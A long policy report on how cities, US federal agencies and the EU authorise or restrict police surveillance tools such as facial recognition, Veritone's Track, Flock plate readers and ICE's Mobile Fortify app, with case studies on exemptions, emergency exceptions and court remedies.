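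Clearview, the best-documented example, sells searches of billions of images that it collected online, so no city had to photograph those people or keep a database of them. Leander paid for access, and Austin's officers got results without a contract of their own.

The agency that buys the tool may not be a police department. In New York, a fire marshal used facial recognition to identify a man in video of a protest. A Manhattan judge later dismissed the criminal case against him, citing violations that included the fire department's "improper and opaque" use of Clearview, according to the Legal Aid Society's *LAS Sues FDNY Over Failure to Release Facial Recognition Records*. A law that binds every city department would cover a search like this, unlike one that names only the police.

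Purchased data reveals more when police can combine it with their own. *Flock is catching flak* (Anderson, 2026) reports that some experts worry more about the software in real-time crime centres, which pools large amounts of data, than about plate readers alone. A council that approves each source separately may never consider what an officer can learn by combining them.

### How common is it?

The documented numbers are small outside New Orleans. Austin's 13 results cover about 20 months, and San Francisco reported five requests since its ban began. These figures are minimums. The Austin count comes mostly from emails with one neighbouring department, so it would not include requests made by phone or to anyone else. In New Orleans, officers dealt with Project NOLA partly through their personal phones.

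Court cases seldom reveal the practice. Investigators rarely mention facial recognition in their reports, and prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about it, because the authorities treat a match as a lead and not as evidence. In Miami, police used the technology to arrest protesters but wrote in their reports only that officers had identified them by "investigative means", and defence lawyers learned about the facial recognition from journalists.

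Records requests help only if the department has records and hands them over. In *NOPD is using images of you from more than 5,000 cameras*, Wollenweber (2025) reports that New Orleans police said they had no records on their use of facial recognition. He later obtained the emails to Lagarde. Of the three cities, only San Francisco disclosed its outside searches in a report that its own law required.

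Borrowed searches are probably more common than the known cases suggest, but nobody has the data to say by how much. In Austin they look like favours between officers who knew whom to ask, while in New Orleans they were part of daily police work. The agencies and companies that run the searches could count them more accurately than the departments that receive the results, since a single fusion centre serves many police forces. But a city council has no power to make those agencies and companies report the searches.

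## What do definitions and exemptions leave outside the rule?

In 2025, about 400 customers, including police departments and universities across the United States, were using a program called Track to follow people through video by their build, hair and clothing. Most laws on facial recognition don't cover it because it doesn't analyse faces. San Diego's surveillance ordinance has a much broader definition, but it now excludes police databases, security cameras on city property, and software that police use to analyse data from approved tools. In December 2025, the city's police used the exclusion for analysis software to sign a contract for a data platform without public review.

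In these cases, police can run the tool themselves and still comply with the law as written, without asking a neighbouring force to run it for them.

### Tracking people without their faces

Laws on facial recognition usually define it by the body part the software examines. San Francisco's code, for example, defines it as an automated or semi-automated process that helps identify or verify a person based on their face.

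The video analytics company Veritone makes Track. It says an investigator picks out a person in one video, and the software builds a profile and looks for similar people in other videos. *MIT Technology Review* watched a demonstration for *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025). Users could search by body size, gender, hair colour and style, shoes, clothing and accessories, and the software could assemble a timeline of someone's movements across places. The footage can come from body cameras, drones, doorbell cameras or YouTube. The algorithm also uses skin tone to tell people apart, but a company spokesperson said users could not search by it.

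| Part of San Francisco's definition | Does Track meet it? |
|---|---|
| An automated or semi-automated process | Yes |
| Helps identify or verify an individual | Arguably; it links appearances of the same person but doesn't supply a name |
| Based on the individual's face | No |

The second row is debatable because the product descriptions conflict. Veritone's page describes Track as "capable of uniquely identifying persons", while a 2026 brief published by Intel says that Track "does not perform automated identification". Under the third row, Track falls outside the definition whichever description is correct.

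Veritone designed the product with these laws in mind. Its chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, told MIT Technology Review that it was meant to help find criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". The company advertises Track as a way for investigators to comply with privacy laws. Jon Gacek, who runs its public-sector business, called it a "culling tool" that finds the important parts of long recordings, and said it was not for general surveillance.

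The ACLU's Jay Stanley called Track "a potentially authoritarian technology", but accepted that it would help police solve some crimes. His colleague Nathan Wessler said that if someone wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter, software that follows them from camera to camera, day after day, is "pretty equivalent to face recognition".

Track is most comparable to facial recognition when police are following someone they have already picked out. It is less useful for naming a stranger, and a change of clothes may defeat it. But it works when a face is hidden or blurred, so police can search footage that facial recognition could not use. A council would need to know how often the software confuses two people who dress alike, but Veritone's product page gives no error rate.

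A law that restricts "biometric" surveillance may not cover Track either. Wessler said the term generally refers to lasting characteristics such as faces, gait and fingerprints, although body size is a borderline case. The Marshall Project (2025) concluded that Track evades most laws intended to restrict facial recognition, but MIT Technology Review could not establish whether police were using it in places that ban facial recognition.

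### Features that arrive after approval

A council approves a tool as it exists on the day of the vote, but suppliers keep changing their software. Veritone updated Track in October 2024 to let users also follow vehicles by make and model. In 2025 Steelberg said the company was less than a year from running it on live video, which would be a much bigger change. In July 2026, Intel's *VeritoneTrack* still described a tool for recorded video.

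The best-documented case of an unapproved feature involves licence plate readers in Mountain View, California. In early 2026 the city's police discovered that their supplier, Flock Safety, had enabled "statewide lookup" on 29 of their 30 cameras without telling them, and that it had been on since the cameras were installed. More than 250 California agencies had run about 600,000 unauthorised searches of the city's records, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026). Another setting had given federal agencies access, in violation of state law and the department's own policy. The police chief shut off all the cameras on 2 February, and the council voted unanimously to end the contract three weeks later.

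A rule requiring a vote on new features would not have prevented this, because the police could not ask for approval of features they didn't know they had. The breach went undetected for more than a year because nobody was reviewing the access logs. Berkeley does have a surveillance ordinance, but in July 2025 its police found that outside agencies had searched the city's plate records with the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the two federal immigration enforcement agencies. Flock's statewide lookup had made the searches possible.

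The Berkeley Police Accountability Board traced the problem partly to Flock's contract, which lets the company make any upgrade it considers necessary to stay competitive, without the customer's consent. In the same contract, Flock promises not to share a city's data except as the agreement provides or the city authorises in writing. The board wanted the council to insist that Flock get written consent before changing any feature that affected access to data.

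The City of San Diego's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) deals with new features more directly. Staff need the council's approval before they use a tool for a purpose, in a manner or in a location that its approved policy does not describe. A new contract also needs further public review if it would expand the tool's capabilities. But police don't need a new vote for an update under an existing contract if they use it for a purpose and in a manner the policy already describes. They only have to list the update in their annual report, which the council may receive a year later.

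The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) tells departments to ask suppliers about every change, including those the department did not request. It also suggests checking that the supplier has applied the agreed settings and not left the defaults in place. Such a check could have caught Mountain View's problem on the first day.

### San Diego's exemptions

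San Diego wrote a broad law because an earlier tool had turned out to do more than expected. In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors, which its Sustainability Department promoted as a way to collect traffic and parking data. More than a year passed before police realised that about 3,000 of the lights had cameras. In 2018 they began using the footage to investigate crimes, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, a group that campaigned against the cameras. In September 2020 the mayor ordered the cameras turned off until the city had an ordinance.

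A council committee had already rejected a policy limited to streetlight data and asked for a general law. That law's definition covers software and devices that collect or analyse information that can be associated with a person or group, and it names facial recognition and gait analysis as examples. Track would fit this definition whether or not it counts as facial recognition.

Police won their first exemption before the ordinance passed. The ordinance voids any non-disclosure agreement that conflicts with its rules, and Police Chief David Nisleit said the department had 16 such agreements with the FBI. He told the council he would have to remove his officers from federal task forces. In June 2022 the council voted 5–4 to exempt those officers, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2022), which campaigns against federal power and opposed the exemption.

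The exemption is broader than Nisleit's concern. It frees these officers from the rules on buying, using and reporting surveillance technology for any work related to their assignment. The ordinance also defines a "federal taskforce" to include any collaboration between city employees and "federal or state employees". A joint team with the state police could therefore qualify even if no federal agency took part and there was no FBI agreement.

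The larger change came in January 2024, when the council approved Mayor Todd Gloria's amendments by 6 votes to 2. It confirmed them in a second vote in February. The amended ordinance excludes, among other things:

- security systems that protect city buildings and other property, including fixed cameras
- emergency dispatch systems, fingerprint scanners, and vehicle and criminal history databases
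- databases that other government agencies manage and the city uses for law enforcement
- software that the police use "to analyze approved or exempted surveillance technology and its associated data"

City officials argued that the original law covered equipment the city could not run without. They said the slow review process made it harder to apply for grants and renew contracts for important tools. Only one system, a network of streetlight cameras and licence plate readers, had completed the process by then, and it had taken eight months, according to Government Technology's *San Diego Signs Sweeping Changes to Surveillance Law*. Pegah Parsi, vice chair of the privacy board, told Courthouse News that she had spent up to 100 hours on the work in some months, but she nevertheless opposed the exemptions.

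The city's case is convincing for emergency dispatch. A council can't realistically refuse to let the city answer 911 calls, so a full review would use up volunteers' time without giving the council much of a choice. The case is weaker for the Automated Regional Justice Information System, a database that more than 80 local, state and federal agencies use. US Customs and Border Protection has access to it, so using it raises the questions about data sharing that residents wanted the ordinance to address. Mytili Bala of PANA, which works with immigrants and refugees, suggested a faster review for tools with grant deadlines. Other critics pointed out that the city had caused some of the delay itself by leaving a board seat vacant and failing to produce a full list of its technologies.

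#### A contract the privacy board didn't see

The exemption for analysis software became important in December 2025, when police signed a free one-year pilot of Flock Nova. The platform combines a department's plate reader records, video, 911 calls, police records and evidence. The contract, which Axios obtained through a records request, also offered "open source intelligence" and data from other police agencies (*Scoop*, 2026). After the first year, the service would have cost $230,000 a year.

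Lieutenant Kristopher McAndrew said Nova was exempt because it analysed data from approved technology. He said police wanted officers to search one platform instead of logging into several, and that Nova would not have included plate reader data. By April 2026 the department had not activated Nova and no longer planned to, because it lacked the resources.

The product's police records and approved cameras are the kinds of sources the exemption describes, but information gathered from the internet is harder to classify as data from an approved or exempted tool. Nobody outside the department had to consider that question, because city departments decide for themselves whether a new tool meets the definition, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026). Tim Blood, who chairs the privacy board, learned of the contract from a reporter. "If something is exempt it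 never gets to us," he said.

The same wording could exempt Track if San Diego's police ran it on footage from approved cameras. Read literally, it could also exempt facial recognition software used on that footage. Critics could reasonably object that the ordinance lists facial recognition as surveillance technology and that the council is very unlikely to have meant to exempt it in a clause about analysis. But the police department would be the first to decide whether the exemption applies.

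#### What the council could still stop

The tools that remained under the ordinance needed renewed approval. In December 2025 the council let police continue using 54 technologies. The privacy board had advised police to stop using plate readers unless they adopted dozens of new rules, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025).

On 16 November 2026 the council reversed course, voting 7–0 to suspend the plate readers and 5–2 to reject the use policy for the streetlight cameras. The city could not separate the cameras from the readers under its contract of nearly $12 million. Police had defended the readers as important crime-fighting tools (Balc, 2026, *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras*). By noon the next day, every officer except two administrators had lost access. Later that week Flock confirmed that it had disconnected its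 services.

This was a clear refusal, and the police complied within a day. The council could reject the use policy for the streetlight cameras because the ordinance required one. The ordinance requires no such policy for the exempted databases or for the cameras on city buildings, so the council would have none to reject.

### Old tools under grandfather clauses

A grandfather clause usually defines existing technology by a date and sets a deadline for reviewing it. San Diego's covers anything the city possessed, used or had under contract before 9 September 2022. The city initially allowed one year to review all of it.

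The city missed that deadline. By July 2023, departments had identified hundreds of items, but none had reached the council for approval, according to KPBS (2023). The council unanimously extended the deadline to September 2026. Times of San Diego reported that the city had about 300 technologies to review, more than 70 of them used by the police, and had reviewed only a few as of 2024.

During those four years, the clause let staff keep using equipment the city had already paid for, and also extend old contracts and sign new ones for existing technology, all without a review. This avoided interruptions to useful services, but it also let the city commit more money to tools the council had never examined. When the council later decided whether to approve a tool, it might also have to consider the cost of ending a contract.

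To meet the September 2026 deadline, departments had to submit a list of their tools, but the council did not have to have voted on all of them. The privacy board would rank the tools by their potential effect on civil rights, and departments then had to send it at least one a month. The 2022 draft set the same slow minimum, although the vote on 54 technologies shows that the city can move faster.

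The ordinance clearly requires the city to stop using an existing tool only if the council has not authorised it within four meetings of first considering it. The city must then stop until the council approves a policy. The four-meeting count does not start while a tool is waiting for the board or for a place on the council's agenda. The ordinance is less clear about whether police can keep using the tool during that wait. It no longer expressly permits them to do so after the deadline, but it sets out a monthly queue, which would make little sense if police had to stop using every tool in it.

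### Emergencies

San Diego's exigency exception applies to danger of death or serious physical injury, or imminent danger of significant property damage. City staff decide whether an emergency exists, "acting in good faith upon known facts". They must then:

1. Report the use and the reasons for it immediately, in writing, to the council and the privacy board.
2. Use the technology only for the emergency and stop when it ends.
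3. Destroy data that is not relevant to the emergency or a continuing investigation.
4. Return the technology within 30 days, unless they start the normal review by then or the council grants more time.

The last condition means that the department can get a tool in an emergency before the council has considered it. If staff file the documents on time, they can keep the equipment but must follow the ordinary rules to use it again. Pittsburgh's exception is looser in one respect, because the 90 days it allows can outlast the danger.

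There seems to be no public count of how often cities have used these exceptions, or how often they filed the required reports afterward. San Diego's annual surveillance report wouldn't provide one, because it covers approved technologies, and emergency use of an unapproved tool goes in a separate report. The Oakland police report on emergency drone use, which the city's privacy commission challenged, is an example of the reporting requirement working, but it doesn't show how many emergency uses went unreported.

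Austin's experience suggests that officers may not seek approval under an exception if they have an easier way to get results. The officers who got face searches from Leander had no approval under the city's exception for imminent danger. Some of their cases involved robberies that had already happened, which would have been hard to present as emergencies. A count of approved exceptions would have missed all of these searches.

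## What must national and state agencies get authorised today?

Police in the European Union can scan faces live in public only if their country has a law that allows it, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In the United States, no general statute requires Congress to approve an AI system before a federal agency uses it. Immigration agents were scanning people's faces with an app called Mobile Fortify before their agency had finished assessing the app's impact.

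### The European ban and its exceptions

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, prohibits police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. The term covers live facial recognition and other systems that identify people at a distance by their bodily features. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, with exceptions for uses that are "strictly necessary" for one of three purposes:

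- searching for missing people, or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying someone suspected of a serious crime listed in an annex, if that country's maximum sentence for it is at least four years

Police can use these exceptions only if their member state has adopted its own law allowing them to. Without one, the ban there is complete. The law must say which purposes and crimes it covers and how police apply for permission. It can allow fewer uses than the Act does, and the state must send its rules to the European Commission within 30 days of adopting them.

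A national law still doesn't let police switch the cameras on whenever they like. They must have assessed the system's effect on fundamental rights and entered it in an EU database. Each use then goes through these steps:

1. Police send a reasoned request to a court or to an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding.
2. The authority checks, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate. It must also be limited to the time, area and people that the purpose strictly requires.
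3. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are targeting. They can't take a decision that harms someone legally on the basis of a match alone.
4. Police notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act. Both report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes the totals.

The permission must be "express and specific", according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*, an explanatory passage of the Act. A general warrant for a city's cameras would not qualify.

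In a justified emergency, police can start without permission if they ask for it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and all the results. They can also register the system late, but the Act has no such exception for the rights assessment.

The Act leaves some uses outside this procedure. Police don't need its prior authorisation to identify someone who refuses or is unable to give their identity during an identity check (*Recital 33*). An article on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, also argues that the word "targeted" is vague enough to let police look for people who are not formally suspects.

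Retrospective facial recognition is not banned either. The Act requires police to get authorisation to search recorded images for a particular suspect, but this requirement is part of its rules for high-risk systems. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, expected these rules to apply from around mid-2026 in its guide *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main obligations for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, according to noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026). The postponement appears to cover the authorisation rule, so police may for now face fewer EU requirements when they search recordings than when they use live facial recognition.

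### Which countries have passed a law?

Italy is the clearest example of a country that has written rules for live facial recognition under Article 5. Its cabinet gave them final approval in August 2026. In Germany, a bill to let the federal police use AI for real-time surveillance had passed the parliament's internal affairs committee by 8 July and was awaiting a final debate, according to The Munich Eye's *German Federal Police Granted Expanded Surveillance Powers with New Legislation*. The governing parties supported it, the Greens and the Left opposed it, and the far-right AfD abstained.

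There is little evidence yet of how the scheme works in practice. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, noted that the rules for enforcing the ban would apply only from 2 August 2026, 18 months after the ban itself took effect. Countries were still choosing the authorities to enforce it. Most of the governments the Commission consulted saw no need to change the list of banned practices, partly because they had too little experience to judge it.

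### Prague and Budapest

Prague's airport shows that the ban could still have an effect. Czech police had used facial recognition there since 2018 to look for wanted and missing people among passengers. The country had no law of the kind Article 5 requires. Police switched the system off in August 2025, after a campaign by the Czech digital rights group Iuridicum Remedium.

This is better evidence than Santa Cruz's ban on a tool nobody was using, because police gave up a working system that they had run for years and that served purposes the Act recognises. But they stopped about six months after the ban took effect, and a Czech law could bring the cameras back if police then obtained permission for each use.

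Hungary had the opposite problem, because its parliament had authorised more than the Act allows. In March 2025 it passed a law that let the authorities ban Pride marches on child-protection grounds and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Taking part in a banned march is a minor offence punishable by a fine, far below the Act's threshold of four years in prison, and a peaceful march is not an imminent threat to life.

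Hungary's best defence was that its system might not be live, since a search looks retrospective if police photograph a crowd and send the pictures to a laboratory for matching. But the Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so that police can't avoid the ban by waiting a little. Rights groups argued that the Hungarian procedure was fast enough to count as real-time.

The Budapest march went ahead in June 2025 with a huge crowd, and police later said they would not take action against people for attending, so the question went unanswered. Hungary's case does show that a parliament's vote is a limited safeguard, since the parliament there wanted the surveillance. The Act's list of purposes matters because a national majority can't add to it.

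### Italy: from a moratorium to 15-day permits

Before the AI Act, a 2021 Italian law suspended the use of facial recognition cameras in public places until the end of 2023, or until new legislation if that came sooner. Parliament later extended the suspension to the end of 2025. It covered both private companies and public bodies. Police could still use the technology if the data protection authority gave a favourable opinion, and prosecutors and courts could use it without one.

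In September 2025 Italy's parliament delegated the writing of permanent rules to the government. The government sent its draft decree to parliament on 24 June 2026, according to the cover page of the Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). Parliamentary committees give an opinion on such decrees, but the cabinet adopts the final text.

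The draft caused a dispute within the governing coalition and with the opposition. On 30 July the Chamber of Deputies halted a vote on it after opposition criticism, according to Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026). A day later, *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) reported that the EU had reminded Italy of the three permitted purposes. The cabinet approved the decree with some changes on 4 August, and Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) linked the changes to the EU's warning.

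Under Article 8 of the decree, senior police commanders can ask to use live facial recognition to prevent specific threats or to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*, the permission must specify the area and the people police are looking for. It lasts for one event or as long as strictly necessary, up to 15 days, with an extension of up to 15 more. Police must also compare faces with a database created for that purpose, so they can't simply search everyone in their files.

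In urgent cases, the draft let police start after telling the prosecutor's office orally and send the request within 24 hours (Libero 24x7's *Riconoscimento facciale e IA, il governo accelera e si accende lo scontro*).

#### Is a prosecutor independent enough?

The most disputed question was who should give permission. The decree assigns the decision on preventive use to the public prosecutor, while police need a judge's permission for use in criminal investigations. Some members of the governing majority wanted a judge to decide in both cases, according to noze.

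The AI Act requires approval from "a judicial authority" or an independent administrative one. The government can point out that Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary and don't take orders from ministers. Critics can cite a 2021 case from Estonia, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs investigations could not authorise police access to phone records. That case concerned a different law, and preventive use may involve no investigation for a prosecutor to direct. The ruling still gives a defendant a serious argument, and requiring a judge's approval would have avoided the problem.

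#### Data that police may keep

Under the decree, police must shut the system down and delete the data if they had no permission or broke the conditions of that permission. The decree makes an exception for data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis" but does not specify what such a basis might be. Under the Act's urgency rule, which has no such exception, police must delete all the data and results if the authority refuses permission.

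Italy's data protection authority had objected to the exception in an opinion of 14 July. It wanted the law to define when police could keep data, and warned that a vague reference to another legal basis would substantially weaken existing safeguards. The cabinet kept the wording and referred to a 2018 decree on police data. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the dispute was reportedly one reason why the official gazette had not published the new decree weeks after its approval.

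The authority did succeed with another objection, which was to automatic face analysis of everyone at a venue. In the final version, according to noze, cameras record without analysing faces, and police may run a search only after a confirmed offence. They must delete the images after seven days unless an investigation is open.

*Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (McConvey, 2026) reported on 1 October that Italy had begun using real-time facial recognition. Italy's yearly reports to the Commission should show how many requests prosecutors received and how many they refused. Until those figures are available, nobody can tell whether the new approval step is a check or a formality.

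### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that lets US immigration agents photograph someone's face and search for it in several government databases. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using it in the spring of 2025. The public learned of it that June, when the news site 404 Media reported on leaked emails.

ICE's facial recognition app uses a system that the government normally reserves for people entering or leaving the country, according to 404 Media's *Congress Pushes DHS for Details on ICE’s New Facial Recognition App*. Officers have wide powers to check people's identities at a border, so members of a congressional committee asked the Department of Homeland Security what legal basis ICE had for using the app inside the United States. The department had told reporters that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", according to a statement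 reproduced by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

ICE's most plausible authority for scanning faces is the general immigration statute, which lets officers question people they believe to be foreigners about their right to be in the country. The statute doesn't mention facial recognition, and it is debatable whether a power to ask questions includes a power to scan a face, particularly if the person refuses. But ICE did not need a new law merely because the tool was new, as it would have under a clause like section 111 of the Total Information Awareness law.

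#### Which assessments had ICE finished?

In a letter that EPIC (2025) published in November, a coalition said ICE had not written a privacy impact assessment specifically for Mobile Fortify. An internal department analysis had found that the app required one.

The second gap concerned AI. In early 2026 the department published its inventory of AI systems, which confirmed for the first time that the app used technology from the Japanese company NEC, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. The inventory classed the app as high-impact. Agents were already using it, but ICE had not finished its AI impact assessment or identified the potential impacts, FedScoop reported.

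This did not necessarily break the White House rules. Memorandum M-25-21 gave agencies until April 2026 to complete its minimum practices or stop using a high-impact system. An agency could therefore use such a system before assessing it, as long as it met the deadline. The inventory came out before April, so it doesn't show whether ICE did.

Meanwhile, agents used the app in one of the year's largest immigration operations. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes the app as integral to Operation Metro Surge in Minnesota, which the city of Minneapolis estimates led to 4,000 arrests. The article is an opinion piece, and the estimate doesn't show how many arrests followed a face scan. But the estimate gives an idea of the scale on which an agency can use a system before assessing its effects.

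#### The version for local police

In November 2025 Customs and Border Protection launched a similar app, Mobile Identify, for state and local officers who help enforce immigration law. ICE then planned a much wider release. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that more than a thousand agencies could get access to an app that checks a person's immigration status from their face.

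Biometric Update reports that the officers would work under ICE's authority through 287(g) agreements, named after the section of immigration law that allows them. That could weaken a city's ban on facial recognition, because an officer with the app might claim to be acting for the federal government. To keep control, a city may have to refuse the agreement as well as the app, but some states don't give cities that choice.

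### What Congress has enacted, and what it has only proposed

Congress has passed general laws on federal use of AI, but they deal with disclosure and management. A 2020 act required the White House budget office to issue guidance to agencies, and a 2022 act required agencies to keep inventories of their AI systems. The public knows who supplied the Mobile Fortify software and which assessment was missing because of the inventory. But an agency can disclose that it hasn't finished an assessment and continue to use the system.

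Defence laws contain narrower limits. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to keep AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and certain other foreign developers off its systems, subject to waivers. The previous year's act stated a policy of keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the Total Information Awareness law, neither provision requires the Pentagon to win a vote in Congress before it deploys a system.

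In homeland security, the closest precedents are still the spending riders on passenger screening from the 2000s. No similar rider appears to have withheld funding for Mobile Fortify.

In September 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced a bill that would prohibit federal agencies from using facial recognition and other biometric surveillance, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, describes it as a moratorium that Congress could lift for individual systems by explicitly authorising them.

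Democrats first introduced a bill of this kind in 2020. Earlier versions required the authorising law to name the agencies, the technology and the permitted purposes. They also withheld certain police grants from states and cities that did not adopt similar limits. None passed. Rosenzweig's 2003 objection about a blocking minority applies to this proposal too. Supporters would presumably accept that, since the same minority can currently block the ban itself.

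| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Does Congress have to approve each system? |
|---|---|---|
| AI guidance and inventories, 2020 and 2022 | Enacted | No |
| Pentagon limits on certain foreign AI, fiscal year 2026 | Enacted | No |
| M-25-21 | White House policy, not a statute | No |
| Biometric moratorium, September 2026 | Proposed | Yes, for federal biometric systems |

### New York's LOADinG Act

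Most of these rules concern police and security agencies, but governments also use software to decide who receives benefits or services. New York's legislature addressed this in 2024 by passing the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December.

The 2024 version covered automated systems that state agencies use to deliver public benefits, or that materially affect people's rights, safety or welfare. It required continuing and meaningful human review of these systems. Agencies also had to test them through impact assessments and send the results to the governor and the legislature. It made an exception for systems whose use was specifically authorised in law, which gave the legislature a role in approving them.

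New York's governor signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would soon amend it, as is common in the state. The amendments of early 2025 turned it mainly into a disclosure law. Agencies must publish information about the automated tools they use in employment decisions, and the state's technology office keeps an inventory of AI systems. The act still protects state workers whose jobs AI might affect, but it no longer appears to require authorisation by statute.

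One practical reason for the change is that the 2024 definition covered a good deal of routine software, a problem San Diego's ordinance also had. Another is that an inventory has to come first, because lawmakers can't regulate systems they don't know about. But residents whose benefits depended on an algorithm were the most exposed to the original problem, and a list of employment tools does little for them.

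### Approving a type of use, or each occasion

| Where | Who must approve? | What does the approval cover? | What happens in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, live facial recognition by police | The national lawmaker, then a court or independent authority | First a set of purposes, then each use | Police can start, then ask within 24 hours |
| Italy, preventive use | The cabinet under powers from parliament, then a prosecutor | One event or up to 15 days, for stated people and places | Oral notice, then a request within 24 hours, under the draft |
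| US federal agencies, high-impact AI | The agency itself | A type of use | The agency's AI officer can waive a safeguard |
| New York State agencies since 2025 | Nobody outside the agency | Nothing, since the duty is to disclose | No special rule |

The European scheme separates two decisions that American pre-approval laws usually combine. A legislature is well placed to decide whether finding missing children justifies scanning crowds, but can't judge whether police have good grounds to do so at a particular station this weekend. A court can judge that, but has no mandate to decide what kind of surveillance a country should accept. When San Francisco supervisors vote on a policy for GPS trackers, they make only the first decision, and the police make every later one.

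Case-by-case approval becomes impractical when officers use a tool many times a day. No court could review every face that an immigration agent scans in the street, so the realistic options for Mobile Fortify are a statute that sets conditions or no outside approval. The AI Act might not have required a court's permission either, because scanning someone who won't give their name is an identity check, which the Act leaves to other laws.

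## Who can stop an agency that skips approval?

In October 2025 a Michigan appeals court ruled that Detroit had broken its surveillance ordinance when it bought gunshot sensors in 2022, but the court did not cancel the contracts. In 2020 a California judge barred Vallejo from operating a phone-tracking device until its council had voted on a privacy policy. A lawsuit over the San Francisco police's use of private cameras failed at trial, and the appeal ended without a decision on the law because the Board of Supervisors had since approved the practice.

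### What remedies can a law offer?

A law can make unapproved surveillance unlawful without giving anyone a practical way to stop it. Someone has to notice the breach, have standing to complain and be able to prove it.

| Remedy | Who can start it? | What do they have to show? |
|---|---|---|
| Court order | A resident or group with a right to sue | A breach that a judge can still correct |
| Damages | A person the tool recorded or tracked | A breach that affected them |
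| Legal fees | A plaintiff who wins | Success in the lawsuit |
| Exclusion of evidence | A criminal defendant | That the evidence came from unapproved use |
| Discipline or a fine | The employer, or a prosecutor if the breach is a crime | That a particular person broke the rule, often knowingly |
| Loss of funds | Congress or the council | Nothing, since a majority vote is enough |
| Outside audit | An auditor or oversight board | That the agency's records don't match the rule |

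Boston lets any person sue over any violation. EFF prefers this to requiring plaintiffs to prove they were watched, because people rarely know when a covert tool has recorded them. Oakland also offers damages, and Davis, California, pays a winning plaintiff's reasonable legal fees in full. Other cities cap the fees they reimburse well below the cost of a case, so residents may need a group that will represent them for free.

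Some ordinances require residents to warn the city before they sue, and block the lawsuit if the city ends the violation. This avoids an expensive case over an honest mistake. But EFF objects that a department can then ignore the law until someone threatens to sue.

Penalties for individual staff depend on whether the authorities are willing to use them. The ACLU model bill counts each unapproved use as a separate violation, so fines for a tool in daily use could add up quickly. But a prosecutor would have to bring the charges, and prosecutors rely on the police for their other cases. The bill also protects employees who report a breach, which matters because they may be the only people who know about it.

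### Detroit's gunshot sensors

Detroit's council unanimously passed its surveillance ordinance in May 2021. A department that wants a new tool must write a specification report, the city's version of an impact report, and post it online at least 14 days before any required meeting or hearing on the purchase. The council must then vote. The ordinance makes it unlawful to fund, acquire or use an unapproved tool, but doesn't expressly let residents sue.

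In late 2023 the local news site BridgeDetroit could not find online any of the annual surveillance reports that the ordinance required. The city told it that the council's report would be released only after a formal records request. According to the police oversight board, the police department's most recent annual report was from 2019, before the ordinance existed. Some departments, however, filed specification reports that they believed were not required. The fire department filed one on drones for monitoring burning buildings, and the police filed one on licence plate readers.

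The lawsuit concerned ShotSpotter, which Detroit's police had first acquired in 2020. In 2022 they wanted to extend the original contract and sign another to cover more of the city. The appeals court's ruling, by Judge Brock Swartzle (2025), in *Eagan v City of Detroit*, sets out the sequence:

| Date in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June to September | The contracts appeared on committee agendas with no report online |
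| 14 September | The police chief gave the council a report |
| 27 September | The council approved the extension |
| 28 September | The city posted the report online |
| 4 October | The council discussed the expansion |
| 11 October | The council approved the expansion |

Residents and a nonprofit sued that November. The city argued that it needed no new permission because the ordinance exempts a new version of a tool if it does not differ significantly from a "previously approved" one. The trial judge ruled for the city in 2023, finding that it had posted the report early enough before the vote on the expansion.

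The appeals court reversed part of that decision by two votes to one. It read "previously approved" to mean approved under the ordinance, which was impossible for a tool the city had acquired before the ordinance existed. Both contracts therefore needed the full process. The court also found that the 14-day period applied before each meeting, not just the final vote, so the city had broken the rule repeatedly. It rejected the residents' other argument, that the report was inadequate, because they could not identify a standard in the ordinance for judging its quality.

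#### Who was entitled to sue?

The ordinance gave the residents no express right to sue, so they had to show that the breach affected them differently from the public at large. Swartzle found that several of them met this test because they lived in a precinct with sensors, while much of the city had none.

Judge Kirsten Frank Kelly (2025), dissenting in *Eagan v City of Detroit*, thought the plaintiffs had no more at stake than anyone else, because people from other precincts could walk through the covered areas and the city could expand the system. Kelly also compared the gunshot sensors to a person who hears a shot and calls the police.

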